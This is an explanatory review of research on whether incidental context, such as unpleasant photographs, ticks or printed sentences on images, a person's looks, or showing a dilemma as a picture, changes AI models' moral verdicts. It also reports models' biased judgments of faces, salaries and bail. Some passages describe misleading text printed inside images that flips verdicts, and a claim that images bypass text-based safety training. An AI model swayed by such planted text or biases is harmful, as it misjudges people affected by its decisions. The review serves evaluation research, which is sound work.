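In a further text experiment, the models judged other people's everyday actions as good, acceptable or wrong. The average probability that GPT-4.1 would answer "It's wrong" was 61% after neutral stories and 87% after unpleasant ones. This result needs confirmation, because Shaw and colleagues also describe GPT-4.1 as an exception to the general pattern on these questions, which conflicts with their detailed figures. Still, strong performance on easy choices does not establish that a model will ignore irrelevant material when it judges others.

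The direction of the effect also varied with the task. On the Reddit posts about personal conflicts, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Qwen3 4B would blame the person who wrote the post to 37%, from 63% after neutral stories.

### How much the picture experiment can support

Shaw and colleagues concede they cannot fully confirm that their moral distractors are irrelevant, but this matters much less in low-ambiguity scenarios than in hard dilemmas. A model might connect the picture to the choice in some strained way in a hard dilemma, but a photograph of garbage could not make it acceptable to run over a pedestrian. The low-ambiguity results therefore give the clearest evidence of an unjustified influence, even though the shifts there are the smallest.

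These results are good evidence about three small models and ten unpleasant photographs. It is less certain that other unpleasant photographs would have the same effect, since a few unusual pictures could account for much of a ten-picture average. The effect could also be smaller in larger models. The tests of model size, step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore irrelevant context all used stories, so they provide only indirect evidence about pictures.

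A change in a model's choices is also not a fault in itself. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that nearly all of 22 models changed their choices in response to morally relevant context, such as how closely the people in a case are related. A model that ignored all context would get a perfect score on Shaw and colleagues' test but do badly on this one.

### The comparison with people

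Shaw and colleagues say their results mirror trends in human moral psychology. The human evidence is weaker than their paper suggests, because the large experiments on disgust found little or no effect on moral judgment. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of research on many kinds of irrelevant influence, finds some evidence but calls it "not strong", citing problems with the methods.

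The comparison also conflates judging others with choosing how to act. If the amplification hypothesis applied to models, an unpleasant picture should make a model condemn the hit-and-run driver more strongly and, if anything, make it less likely to choose the wrong action itself. In the low-ambiguity scenarios, unpleasant pictures made models more likely to choose the wrong action.

That result is closer to the cinnamon roll and lawnmower studies, which measured helping. Only the text experiment on other people's actions resembles amplification. Shaw and colleagues illustrate the parallel with a 2011 paper by Kevin Smith and colleagues, but that paper is about disgust sensitivity, a lasting trait, so it does not show that exposure to something disgusting changes a judgment.

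The measurements on models would still hold even if every human finding failed to replicate, but we could no longer explain them by saying that the models have picked up a known human bias. The models might instead be influenced by pictures that people would mostly ignore.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a feeling to short descriptions of everyday conduct, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". The seven models they tested generally rated the conduct as more acceptable with positive feelings and less acceptable with negative ones. The largest average shifts, for Qwen3 8B, were 1.21 points up and 1.15 points down on a seven-point scale. Human raters showed no such systematic pattern.

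However, the feelings in this experiment belonged to the person whose conduct the models were judging, so they may not have been incidental. Remorse, for instance, led the models to judge conduct as more acceptable, even though it is a negative emotion. That is reasonable if remorse shows that the person recognises they did wrong.

### Later tests and newer models

There appears to be no published replication of the picture experiment, either on the original three models or on the vision-language models current in late 2026. Related studies cover parts of the question.

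The closest study is *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, 2026). Ong showed six older models AI-generated pictures of kind or aggressive behaviour, then had them play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate than if both defect. Five of the six models defected significantly more often after the aggressive pictures than after the kind ones.

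Ong's experiment had no neutral pictures, but its results suggest that the presence of a picture can matter more than its content. Mistral's Pixtral 12B defected in 74 of 200 rounds with no picture, compared with an average of 126 after kind pictures and 147 after aggressive ones. A kind picture should not encourage defection, so most of the change probably came from something other than the behaviour shown. Llama 3.2 defected in about 159 rounds after either type of picture and 172 with none. The experiment also measured cooperation in a game, which is not quite the same as moral judgment.

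The best evidence on newer models is a text-only study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reused the thirty stories from Shaw and colleagues on eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without a story before the case. The researchers then used another model to turn the lists into vectors and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction.

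Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the irrelevant material left the moral content of the answers largely intact. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, sometimes scored no better than the level for unrelated cases, which shows that the measure can detect instability. But the stories often changed how many features the eight main models listed.

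This is encouraging, but the score for unrelated cases is an easy standard to beat. A model could drop one important consideration from its list and still produce an answer much closer to its original than to an answer about a different case. A stricter standard would be the score for two separate answers to the same unaltered case. Kilov and colleagues also did not ask for verdicts, so a model could list the same features before and after an unpleasant story and still reach a different verdict.

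## Do marks, writing or a person's looks inside the picture change the verdict?

Marks and writing on a picture change the verdicts of open vision-language models. In the main experiment, a tick or a cross in the corner reversed about one verdict in eight, and a misleading sentence or two printed on the image reversed about one in four. A person's looks clearly affect what models say about that person's character, but researchers have hardly tested whether looks also affect verdicts on what the person did.

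### Ticks, crosses and printed text

Liu and colleagues tested 23 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Gemma families on cases from Moralise. The flip rate is the share of cases where changing the photograph switched the verdict between "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong".

Moralise sorts its cases into three domains. Averaged over the 23 models, the flip rates were:

| Moral domain | Example of a topic | Tick or cross | Printed text |
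|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Integrity | 11.6% | 22.8% |
| Interpersonal | Fairness | 12.9% | 24.7% |
| Societal | Justice | 13.0% | 26.5% |

The sentences reversed considerably more verdicts when the researchers typed them into the question than when they appeared in the image. Other kinds of verbal pressure also had larger effects than the changes to the image.

The stability of verdicts varies more among topics within a single domain than between domains. Harm and reciprocity are both interpersonal topics, yet the symbols reversed 8.4% of verdicts about harm and 15.4% of those about reciprocity. For printed text, the figures were 16.6% and 30.2%. Harm had the lowest flip rates of all 13 topics, perhaps because an obvious injury leaves less room for doubt. Liu and colleagues conclude that societal questions are the least stable because they depend on abstract ideas, but the gaps between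 domains are small.

The models differed from one another far more than the domains did. These are some of the flip rates, averaged over the 13 topics:

| Model | Tick or cross | Printed text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 25.8% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 22.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 7.1% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23.3% | 35.7% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 5.7% | 30.0% |
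| InternVL3.5 38B | 16.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.6% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.2% | 28.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 20.3% | 15.1% |
| Average of all 23 models | 12.7% | 25.5% |

Whether larger models are less affected by symbols depends on the model family. In Qwen2.5-VL, the rate of changed verdicts falls from 25.8% for the smallest model to 7.1% for the largest. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the larger model in the table changes its verdict about three times as often as the smaller one. A model that is rarely affected by symbols can still be affected by text. Qwen2.5-VL 32B changed few of its verdicts when shown ticks and crosses, but about a third when shown the printed sentences. Qwen3-VL 30B, which generated those sentences for the experiment, had the second-highest flip rate for printed text of all 23 models.

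Liu and colleagues doubt that LLaVA-1.6 7B held firmer moral views than the other models, although it looks like the most stable one in the table. They think some of the older LLaVA models had such limited vision that they relied mainly on the accompanying text, so changing the image had little effect. This explanation fits the behaviour of LLaVA-1.6 7B, which gave up nearly all its verdicts when a user kept disputing them in words. Removing the photograph and seeing whether the verdicts stayed the same would be a more direct check. A low flip rate is hard to interpret unless the model also responds when something relevant in the picture changes.

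The experiment had no neutral mark, such as a grey circle in the same corner. Any change to the pixels could flip the verdict in a close case, whatever the change meant. In Shaw and colleagues' experiment with unrelated photographs, neutral pictures produced most of the shift in hard dilemmas. If Liu and colleagues always chose the symbol that contradicted the first verdict, every flip would appear to follow the symbol, including flips that any mark would have caused. The 12.7% average is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the ticks' and crosses' meaning in these cases, unless a neutral mark would have prevented some flips.

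### Whether a tick or a sentence is incidental

A tick on the photograph of the woman with the wallet is no evidence about whose money she kept, but people use ticks and crosses to comment on pictures. A safety leaflet, for example, may put a tick next to the right way to lift a box and a cross next to the wrong way. A model that receives a photograph with a red cross on it could therefore reasonably infer that somebody disapproves of what the photograph shows.

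That inference still wouldn't justify a new verdict. If the user had typed "I disapprove of this", the message would have given the model one person's opinion but no new facts about the wallet. That opinion might decide a case where the model had no verdict, but it is a poor reason to reverse a defensible one. Changing the verdict because of a cross is therefore an error, though it is more like giving in to a user who disagrees than like judging the woman more harshly because of rubbish on the street.

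Whether printed text is incidental depends on its content. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a refugee is forcibly separated from their children, and the invented background describes the refugee as a criminal who stole something. The researchers point out that leaving the children without proper care is wrong whether or not the parent is a thief. A model that changed its verdict because of the theft would be making a mistake.

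Other invented backgrounds may well be relevant, because the researchers instructed Qwen3-VL 30B to describe a context that would "render" the situation morally wrong or not morally wrong. For example, the text on the wallet photograph might read, "The owner had told her to keep twenty dollars." If that is true, she did nothing wrong, and a model would be correct to change its verdict from "wrong" to "not wrong."

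The remaining difficulty is whether to believe the text. Words in a photograph may come from a shop sign, a newspaper caption or someone who wants to mislead the viewer, and a model often cannot tell which. A careful person might reply that the act was acceptable if the claim is true, but the models could answer only with a single letter.

The flip rate for printed text thus includes both mistakes and some changes of verdict that may be reasonable. Researchers could separate the two by asking people to judge each case assuming the printed text is true, then counting only the models' flips in cases where people's verdicts stayed the same. Until someone does this, the results for symbols are better evidence of an unjustified influence, even though their effect is half as large.

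### Looks and judgments of character

A person's looks are less likely than a tick mark to be a message from whoever sent the picture. Several research groups have asked models what the person in a picture is like, and either changed that person's looks or compared closely matched pictures of different people.

*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) studied attractiveness with photographs of 462 people in identical clothing with neutral expressions. Each photograph came in an original version and one altered with a popular beauty filter. Human raters had found 96% of the faces more attractive with the filter. Seven open models, with 4 to 13 billion parameters, answered 91 questions about each picture by choosing between two options, such as "confident" and "insecure". The researchers varied the order of the options and averaged the answers.

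Thirty-three of the questions offered a choice between a good trait and a bad one, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". The filter made a statistically significant difference on 92.6% of these questions, averaged over the seven models, and the difference nearly always favoured the filtered face. Across all 91 questions, which also covered jobs and living conditions, the figure was 83.8%. The paper's abstract gives 94.8% and 86.2%, but the results for the individual models average to the lower figures.

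These percentages are the share of questions on which the filter made a detectable difference, not the size of that difference, which may have been small. The effect was stronger for women's faces than for men's in all seven models.

When a model is asked to judge character from a face alone, it also has no other information to use. Gulati and colleagues deliberately left out a neutral option, so a model could not reply that a face does not show whether someone is trustworthy. A moral case usually includes facts about what the person did, and those facts may reduce the influence of looks.

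In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the apparent race and sex of a face while keeping the rest of the scene as similar as possible. They started with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations and used an image generator to make ten versions of each, showing men and women who looked White, Black, Asian, Latino or Middle Eastern. They tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

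In one task, a model saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the person it would be more comfortable asking for directions, which is close to a judgment of trust. If looks made no difference, the more successful of any two groups would win about 56% of their comparisons on average, rather than exactly half, because they met at most 48 times and chance would create some imbalance. It won 72% with GPT-5, and from 68% (Gemini) to 79% (Qwen3-VL-Plus) with the other three models that Chen and colleagues analysed in this way. The models tended to choose women as more approachable but men as higher earners. On the earnings question, the more successful group won 88% to 93% of the time.

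The instructions make these results hard to interpret as the models' own judgments. Chen and colleagues told the models to take part in a study of stereotypes and approximate how people in society judge others by appearance, so a model that gave the stereotypical answer was following the prompt. The researchers report that results were stable under other wordings, which reduces this worry but does not remove it for readers who want to know how a model would judge without such a prompt. They also discarded 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer, and refusals were most common on the question about asking for directions.

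The salary task in the same study had no such instruction. The model acted as a hiring manager, read a short biography, looked at a portrait and recommended a salary. The researchers paired 80 portraits with 50 biographies for each of the six occupations, making 24,000 combinations. Changing only the face changed the recommendations. The largest differences were for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for people who did not look White. In other occupations, the differences were sometimes smaller or went the other way, and those between men and women were usually small.

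### Looks and judgments about crime

In experiments, mock jurors gave more guilty verdicts to defendants with untrustworthy-looking faces, even when the case was the same. There is much less evidence on whether models that judge a face untrustworthy are also more likely to judge the person guilty.

In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) created PAIRS, a set of AI-generated pictures of 50 everyday scenes. Each scene has four versions, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. Ten of the scenes could show either a crime or something innocent. For example, a person opening a window might be a burglar or the owner of the house.

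The researchers asked four early models, including LLaVA, which of the two explanations was right. No model gave significantly different answers for Black and white people. With only twenty pictures of each group, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

A difference did appear when the models described the pictures or wrote stories about them. For a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used words about crime or prison for the Black man, three did for the white man, and none did for the white woman. In two other scenes, one model mentioned a gun in its text about Black people, although the pictures showed no gun. Fraser and Kiritchenko found clear bias against Black men or Black women in three of the ten scenes, but the pattern was not uniform: for a person in a ski mask, one model described only the white man as a criminal. A question with two fixed answers can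 evidently miss associations that affect a longer reply.

These questions are about what is happening in the picture, not whether it is wrong. Almost everyone agrees that burglary is wrong, so a model's answer depends on whether it identifies the scene as a burglary. If skin colour affects that identification, it could indirectly change a moral verdict, but the experiment did not measure moral verdicts.

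Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Judging by Appearances?*, tested a task closer to a court decision. They paired the unchanged facts of each Indian bail case with police photographs from Illinois of Black and white men and women. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then decided whether to grant bail. Basu and colleagues report no statistically significant differences between the four groups.

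This result is less reassuring than it seems, because neither of the researchers' fairness measures necessarily changes if a model refuses bail to one group more often. The first measure is how often a refusal matched the real court's decision in each group. The second compares how often the model refused bail to people who should have received it and to people who should not.

Suppose the court granted bail in 60 of 100 hypothetical cases. A model that ignores the facts refuses bail in 80 of the 100 cases when the face is Black and in 50 when it is white. If its refusals are spread evenly across the cases, 40% of them will match the court's decision for both groups. Within each group, it will also refuse bail at the same rate to people who deserve it and people who do not. Both measures will therefore show perfect equality, even though the model refuses bail far more often when the face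 is Black.

The real models were not quite this bad, but Qwen2.5-VL came close. In every group, about 38% of its refusals matched the court's decision, and it refused bail to people who deserved it 96% to 97% as often as to people who did not. Three of the four models agreed with the court in fewer than half of all cases. The results therefore don't rule out that looks substantially affect how often these models refuse bail. Comparing refusal rates directly for the same cases would be more informative, but it would still concern release before trial, which depends on more than whether the accused is likely to be guilty.

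Some newer tests still ask mainly about impressions. *FairLens* (2026) includes twelve legal questions about people in pictures. One asks whether the person appears to be committing a crime, and others ask whether they look suspicious or like a threat. Half of the questions imply that any such concern would be wrong, for instance by asking what could create "a mistaken impression of aggression or criminal intent". These questions can reveal which stereotypes a model knows, but the answers are not verdicts on anyone's conduct.

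No published experiment appears to show a model the same act with only the person's looks changed and ask whether the act was wrong. In the wallet case, such an experiment would give the woman a different face and repeat the question about the twenty dollars. Clothing and facial expression have received even less attention as separate causes, because researchers have mostly tried to hold them constant. They are also harder to treat as incidental. A smirk during the handover might suggest the woman knew she was taking advantage of the owner, and a police uniform would suggest she had a duty to return all the money.

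### What else changes when someone edits a picture

To test whether a face affects the verdict, an experimenter needs two pictures that differ in that face but match in everything else that could affect the verdict. Image generators can produce many such pairs, but they often change more than requested. An edit meant to make the woman with the wallet look poorer might also give her a harder expression or make the street dirtier. If the verdict then changed, the experimenter could not tell which change caused it.

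*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) shows how strong this tendency can be. The researchers asked image generators from OpenAI and Google to make AI-generated faces look gay or straight. In a small trial, the generators sometimes added a romantic partner, a rainbow pin or a flag, so the researchers banned extra people and symbols in the main experiment. A separate program still told the two sets of pictures apart 83% to 88% of the time. When both sets came from the same request, it did little better than guessing.

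In another experiment, the researchers asked the generators for pictures of the same person with or without a criminal record. They told the generators not to add signs or numbers and not to make the picture look like a police photograph. The program could still tell the two versions apart about 77% of the time for Google's generator and 86% for OpenAI's. A criminal record isn't visible, so the generators must have used other features to suggest it. An experiment that used these pictures to study the effect of a criminal record would measure the effect of those features instead.

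More carefully edited real photographs have the same problem to a lesser degree. Chen and colleagues found that their edits also changed the area outside the face, though only about a sixth as much as the face itself. In 12.1% of the versions, the person's expression differed from the usual one for that photograph, for example by becoming a smile, which could affect a model's choice of whom to approach for directions. When the researchers removed those versions, the models' preferences between groups remained very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

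Another flaw came from changing the sex of the face but not the body. When models estimated a person's salary from a photograph, their estimates were about 11% higher for men's faces than for women's if the face matched the original body, and about 15% higher if it did not. The mismatch did not create the difference, though it may have exaggerated it.

The beauty filter used by Gulati and colleagues raises two further problems. It also made people look younger, so a model that preferred young faces could produce some of the same results as one that preferred attractive faces. And because only one picture in each pair went through the filter, a model might respond to traces of the editing, such as unusual skin texture, rather than to beauty. Chen and colleagues avoided this second problem by leaving out the original photographs and comparing only versions made by the same generator.

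*SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) describes another way to limit unwanted changes. The method starts with captions that are identical except for words about social attributes, such as race or gender. A technique called cross-attention control helps the generator keep the parts of the picture that correspond to the unchanged words. The method produces more pictures than the experiment needs, then filters them strictly and keeps only the best. This removes obvious failures, but differences too small for the filter to detect can remain.

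Fraser and Kiritchenko checked their pictures by eye and accepted small background differences that seemed irrelevant to a human viewer. They acknowledge that these differences might still affect a model, but argue that it would also be a problem if tiny changes increased the model's bias. That is a fair criticism of the model, but it doesn't show that race or sex caused a particular change in its answers. Experimenters can better isolate the cause by making several independent edits of the same attribute and by having the generator redraw the person without changing that attribute. If redrawing the person changes the verdict as often as editing the attribute does, there is no reason to attribute the changes to the person's looks.

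## Does showing a dilemma instead of describing it change the verdict?

Models often give a different verdict on a dilemma when it is shown in a picture instead of described in text, and the number of lives at stake then has little effect on some models' verdicts. The two main experiments don't show which of the many differences between text and picture changed the verdicts, and neither tests an incidental feature on its own.

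### One dilemma in three forms

In March 2026, Yang and colleagues published a comparison built on 23 basic dilemmas, each in many computer-generated versions. The 84,240 samples fall into three sets:

| Set | Samples | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 2,105 | The ratio of lives saved to lives lost, in nine dilemmas |
| Single Feature | 71,895 | One attribute of the people at a time, with equal numbers on both sides, in all 23 dilemmas |
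| Interaction | 10,240 | Numbers, race, sex and profession together, in the trolley problem only |

The six models were LLaVA-v1.6-34B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, LLaMA-3.2-90B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash. They had to answer yes or no without explaining their answers. In the published examples, "yes" means taking the action, such as pressing the button that diverts the trolley.

Each model answered from the typed description (text), from its own typed caption plus the words it had copied from the picture (caption), and from the picture itself (image). The total effect of the format is then the sum of two parts:

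image − text = (caption − text) + (image − caption).

The first part should reflect the detail that a caption adds, and the second the visual input itself.

### Numbers of lives, and harm as a means

In the Quantity set, the ratio of people saved to people killed by acting runs from 1:10 to 10:1. When LLaMA-3.2-90B was given the dilemmas as text, its rate of acting rose from 0.1 at 1:10 to 0.6 at 10:1. With images, the rate stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. Most models' caption results were close to their text results, so added detail does not explain the change.

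The most worrying result in the study is that, with images, LLaMA became about three times as likely to kill ten people to save one. Thoughtful people disagree about whether to kill one person to save ten, but hardly anyone defends the reverse. The model also became less likely to act when acting would save the most lives, so an average over all the ratios would have hidden much of the problem.

The other models varied. Qwen3-VL-8B barely distinguished between saving one life and saving five with images, while the larger Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent. Gemini-2.5-flash was about as sensitive to the numbers with images as with text. LLaVA acted about 10% of the time with text and nearly always with images, but the numbers had little effect on its answers in any of the three conditions. It may have tended to answer "yes" to pictures. Asking some questions in reverse, such as "Will you leave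 the button alone?", would test this.

Yang and colleagues also examined two features of the act itself: whether the harm is a means to saving others, as when someone pushes a man in front of a trolley to stop it, or only a side effect, and whether the person acting benefits. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature changes the log odds of acting, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of acting. A negative value means the feature makes the model less likely to choose to act.

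| Model and feature | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, harm as a means | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, harm as a means | Not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, benefit to oneself | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

If LLaMA would otherwise act half the time, having to use people as a means lowers that to 40% when the dilemma is presented as text (a coefficient of −0.42) and raises it to 51% when it is presented as an image (+0.06). The model's reluctance to use people as a means thus disappeared. The coefficient rose by 0.18 from text to caption and by 0.30 from caption to image, so more than a third of the change happened before the model had to decide from a picture.

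Gemini also treated self-interest consistently across the three conditions, but it favoured its own benefit more than the other models did, so a model's verdicts can be stable and still be bad.

### The picture also contains the text

In the image condition, the picture contains both the scene and its written description. The only typed text is the instruction to answer yes or no, so the model has to read the description from the picture. The difference between the caption and image conditions could therefore come from the scene or from moving the description from typed text into the picture.

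The models' ability to copy out the printed words does not settle this. Copying was less accurate in the Interaction set, where LLaMA's copies were only 84% similar to the original and GPT-4o-mini's 67%, counting refusals to copy. A copy can also score high despite an important mistake, since misreading "six" as "two" barely lowers the similarity of a whole paragraph. And a model may copy words correctly on request but use them less when it decides.

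Research on questions with no moral content suggests that models can change their answers just because they read the question from an image. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as typed text, as black print on a white background, and as a mixture of the two. They counted only questions that the model had transcribed perfectly. Depending on the model, between 6.6% and 90.7% of these questions got the same answer in all three forms. For GPT-4o-mini, which Yang and colleagues also tested, the share was 71.3%. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) lists similar findings from several other groups.

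Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found a pattern much like the one in the moral dilemmas. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems from typed text but only 30.7% from pictures of the same text, although the pictures contained no scene to distract it. When it transcribed the pictures first and answered from its transcripts, it solved 94.8%. GPT-5.2, however, did about as well with pictures as with text. In some cases, changing only the font altered accuracy by up to 38 percentage points.

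Models make further errors when they have to recognise what a picture shows. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of the words in general-knowledge questions with pictures of the things they named. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.6 points across 42 models, and by 4.2 points in Gemini-3-Flash, the least affected. Adding blank white pictures to the original text changed accuracy by no more than a point. Pictures of the printed words lowered accuracy much less than pictures of the things did.

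Yang and colleagues could add two conditions to separate the effect of reading text in an image from the effect of seeing the drawing. One would show the printed description on a blank background, and the other would pair the typed description with a scene that contains no writing. If verdicts changed as much with the blank background as with the drawn scene, the drawings would not be the cause.

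A caption is useful for checking what a model has recognized in an image, but the prompt in the caption condition also told the model to describe the consequences and the "related moral conflict". The model therefore had its own written account of the dilemma when it decided. It had no such account in the image condition, which may explain part of the change.

The drawings also limit how far the results apply to household robots and self-driving cars. A robot's camera records real people, usually without a paragraph explaining the choice. The video-game style might also lead a model to respond as if nobody would really be hurt, much as a comedy clip may lead people to treat the footbridge dilemma as a joke.

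### Are weaker preferences between people a moral loss?

When the models read the Single Feature dilemmas as text, they had clear preferences about whom to save. They favoured humans over animals, the young over the old and civilians over criminals. They also favoured women over men, the poor over the rich, the unhealthy over the healthy and the less educated over the well educated. With images, nearly all of these preferences shrank towards zero. Yang and colleagues describe this as a collapse of social values that the models maintain in language.

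The description fits some of the preferences better than others. A model that no longer prefers saving a child to saving a sheep has lost something important, but many people would say that someone's sex or education should not affect whether they are saved. The numbers on the two sides were equal, so an impartial model would have no preference in those cases, and a move towards zero would be an improvement.

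For *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, changing details such as the race, religion or occupation of the people involved, and counted any difference in verdict between versions as an inconsistency. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten scenarios in its ordinary mode and on one when it reasoned first, which Madur counts as progress. But whether a model should give the same verdict depends on whether the changed detail is morally relevant.

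Still, the images probably didn't make the models fairer. Defensible and questionable preferences weakened together, and several models also became less sensitive to the number of lives. A simpler explanation is that the models made less use of the information in general. The drawings show a person's age and profession, but only the printed words mention wealth, fitness or education. If preferences based on those three weakened as well, the characters' appearance cannot be the direct reason.

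### How character could account for 95% of the decisions

Yang and colleagues report that character attributes accounted for 58% of the influence on Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions with captions and 95% with images, while the influence of numbers fell from about 22% to under 5%. They conclude that images amplify demographic bias. These figures seem to contradict the collapse, because a model that treats different groups as equivalent should not base its decisions almost entirely on which group people belong to.

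The researchers calculated the percentages indirectly, by training a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, to predict each vision-language model's answers from the features of the dilemma. They then used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it, and scaled the results to add up to 100%.

A factor's share can therefore grow while its influence shrinks. Suppose, in invented units, that character contributes 58 to the decisions with captions, the numbers contribute 22, and a general tendency to act or not to act contributes 20. With images, the contributions fall to 19, 0.5 and 0.5. Character's influence has fallen by about two-thirds, but its share has risen from 58% to 95%.

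The calculation also ignores the direction of each effect, as a measure of absolute shift does. If a doctor on the track makes the model more likely to act in some scenes and less likely in others, both effects increase character's share, but they cancel out in the average preference for doctors, which is signed.

The two results also come from different samples. The weaker preferences appeared across 23 dilemmas with equal numbers on both sides and many kinds of attribute. The 95% comes from the trolley problem alone, where the numbers varied and the only attributes were race, sex and profession. Both results can be true, but together they do not show that images made the models more prejudiced. To test that, the researchers could take pairs of trolley scenes that differ only in one person's race and compare how often the verdict flips with captions and with images. The Interaction set already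 contains the necessary combinations.

### Is this fast thinking?

Yang and colleagues explain their results with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They suggest that text leads models to deliberate, while images trigger something like intuition.

The best-known theory of this kind about moral judgment is Joshua Greene's. As *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* explains, Greene holds that quick processing typically produces judgments that fit rights and duties, such as a refusal to kill one person to save others, while slower processing typically produces judgments that weigh harms and benefits. If images made models process dilemmas quickly, their judgments should depend less on the number of lives at stake and weigh more heavily against using harm as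 a means. LLaMA's judgments did depend less on the number of lives, but they no longer weighed against using harm as a means.

Experiments on mental imagery in people also suggest the opposite effect. *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* reports that people who tend to think in pictures disapproved more of sacrificing one person for the greater good, and that a task that interfered with visual imagery reduced this disapproval. The paper attributes the effect to people picturing the harm.

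Some virtual reality experiments give a different result. In *Virtual Morality*, 10% of participants who read the footbridge dilemma said they would push the man, while 63.3% pushed him in a simulation. Other experiments found no such gap. In one described in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, 90% of people in virtual reality diverted a trolley to save five, about the same share as in written studies. According to the review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, the earliest experiment put only 36 people through the simulation. The findings conflict, so the models could not be copying a settled human response to seeing a dilemma.

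Even in people, speed and verdict are less closely linked than the analogy requires. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* reports three experiments that support a "soft" version of Greene's theory, in which emotion and deliberation each affect both deontological and utilitarian judgments.

A more basic objection is that Yang and colleagues required one-word answers in every condition, so the models had little chance to deliberate over text or images. A lack of written reasoning therefore cannot explain the difference between the two. Sun and colleagues did find that images can discourage reasoning, as most of their models gave far shorter answers to pictures and left out their reasoning.

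Madur tested deliberation more directly by turning the reasoning mode of five newer models on and off. Across 100 written scenarios, this changed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. They suggest that reasoning first usually doesn't change a verdict on a written dilemma.

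Yang and colleagues also argue that images bypass safety training that works on text, and cite Gemini's refusals as evidence. But refusals were already rare with text, and fell from 1.06% of text dilemmas to 0.51% of image dilemmas in the Single Feature set, and from 0.55% to 0.06% in the trolley problem. The researchers had also set Gemini's adjustable safety filters to block nothing. Refusals this rare are weak evidence of how safety training affected the other 99% of answers.

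### A choice from a video game

*ABHBench*, a November study by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), takes its dilemmas from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids that look like people. In one chapter, the player is an android who helps the police. An inventor offers information that could save human lives, but only if the player shoots the inventor's android assistant. The researchers compared this chapter with a short written version that leaves out the game's names, collecting 118 answers from each model for each version.

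Nine of the twelve models chose to shoot significantly less often in the game than in the written version (p < 0.1). GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell from 100% to 0%. The other three models chose to shoot in fewer than 4% of their answers to the written version, so their rates could not fall much further. All nine differences also meet the stricter, more usual threshold of 0.05, and seven would remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

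That count does not compare words with pictures. The game chapter adds dialogue, the story so far and notes that the model has written to itself, as well as screenshots. For seven models, Li and colleagues added some of these separately to the written version. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model shot the assistant:

| Model | Written version | With images | With dialogue | With both | Full game chapter |
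|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.3 | 40.2 | 64.2 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 77.1 | 13.6 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 57.6 | 41.1 | 13.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 19.9 | 53.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Images alone lowered the rate for every model, though hardly at all for Mistral Small 3.1. Dialogue alone also lowered it for every model, so a large part of the difference can arise without images. Adding images to the dialogue had no consistent effect. It lowered o3's rate by 47 points but raised the two Mistral models' rates by 33 and 25 points. o3's verdict depended heavily on how the researchers presented the choice, even though the model reasons at length before it answers.

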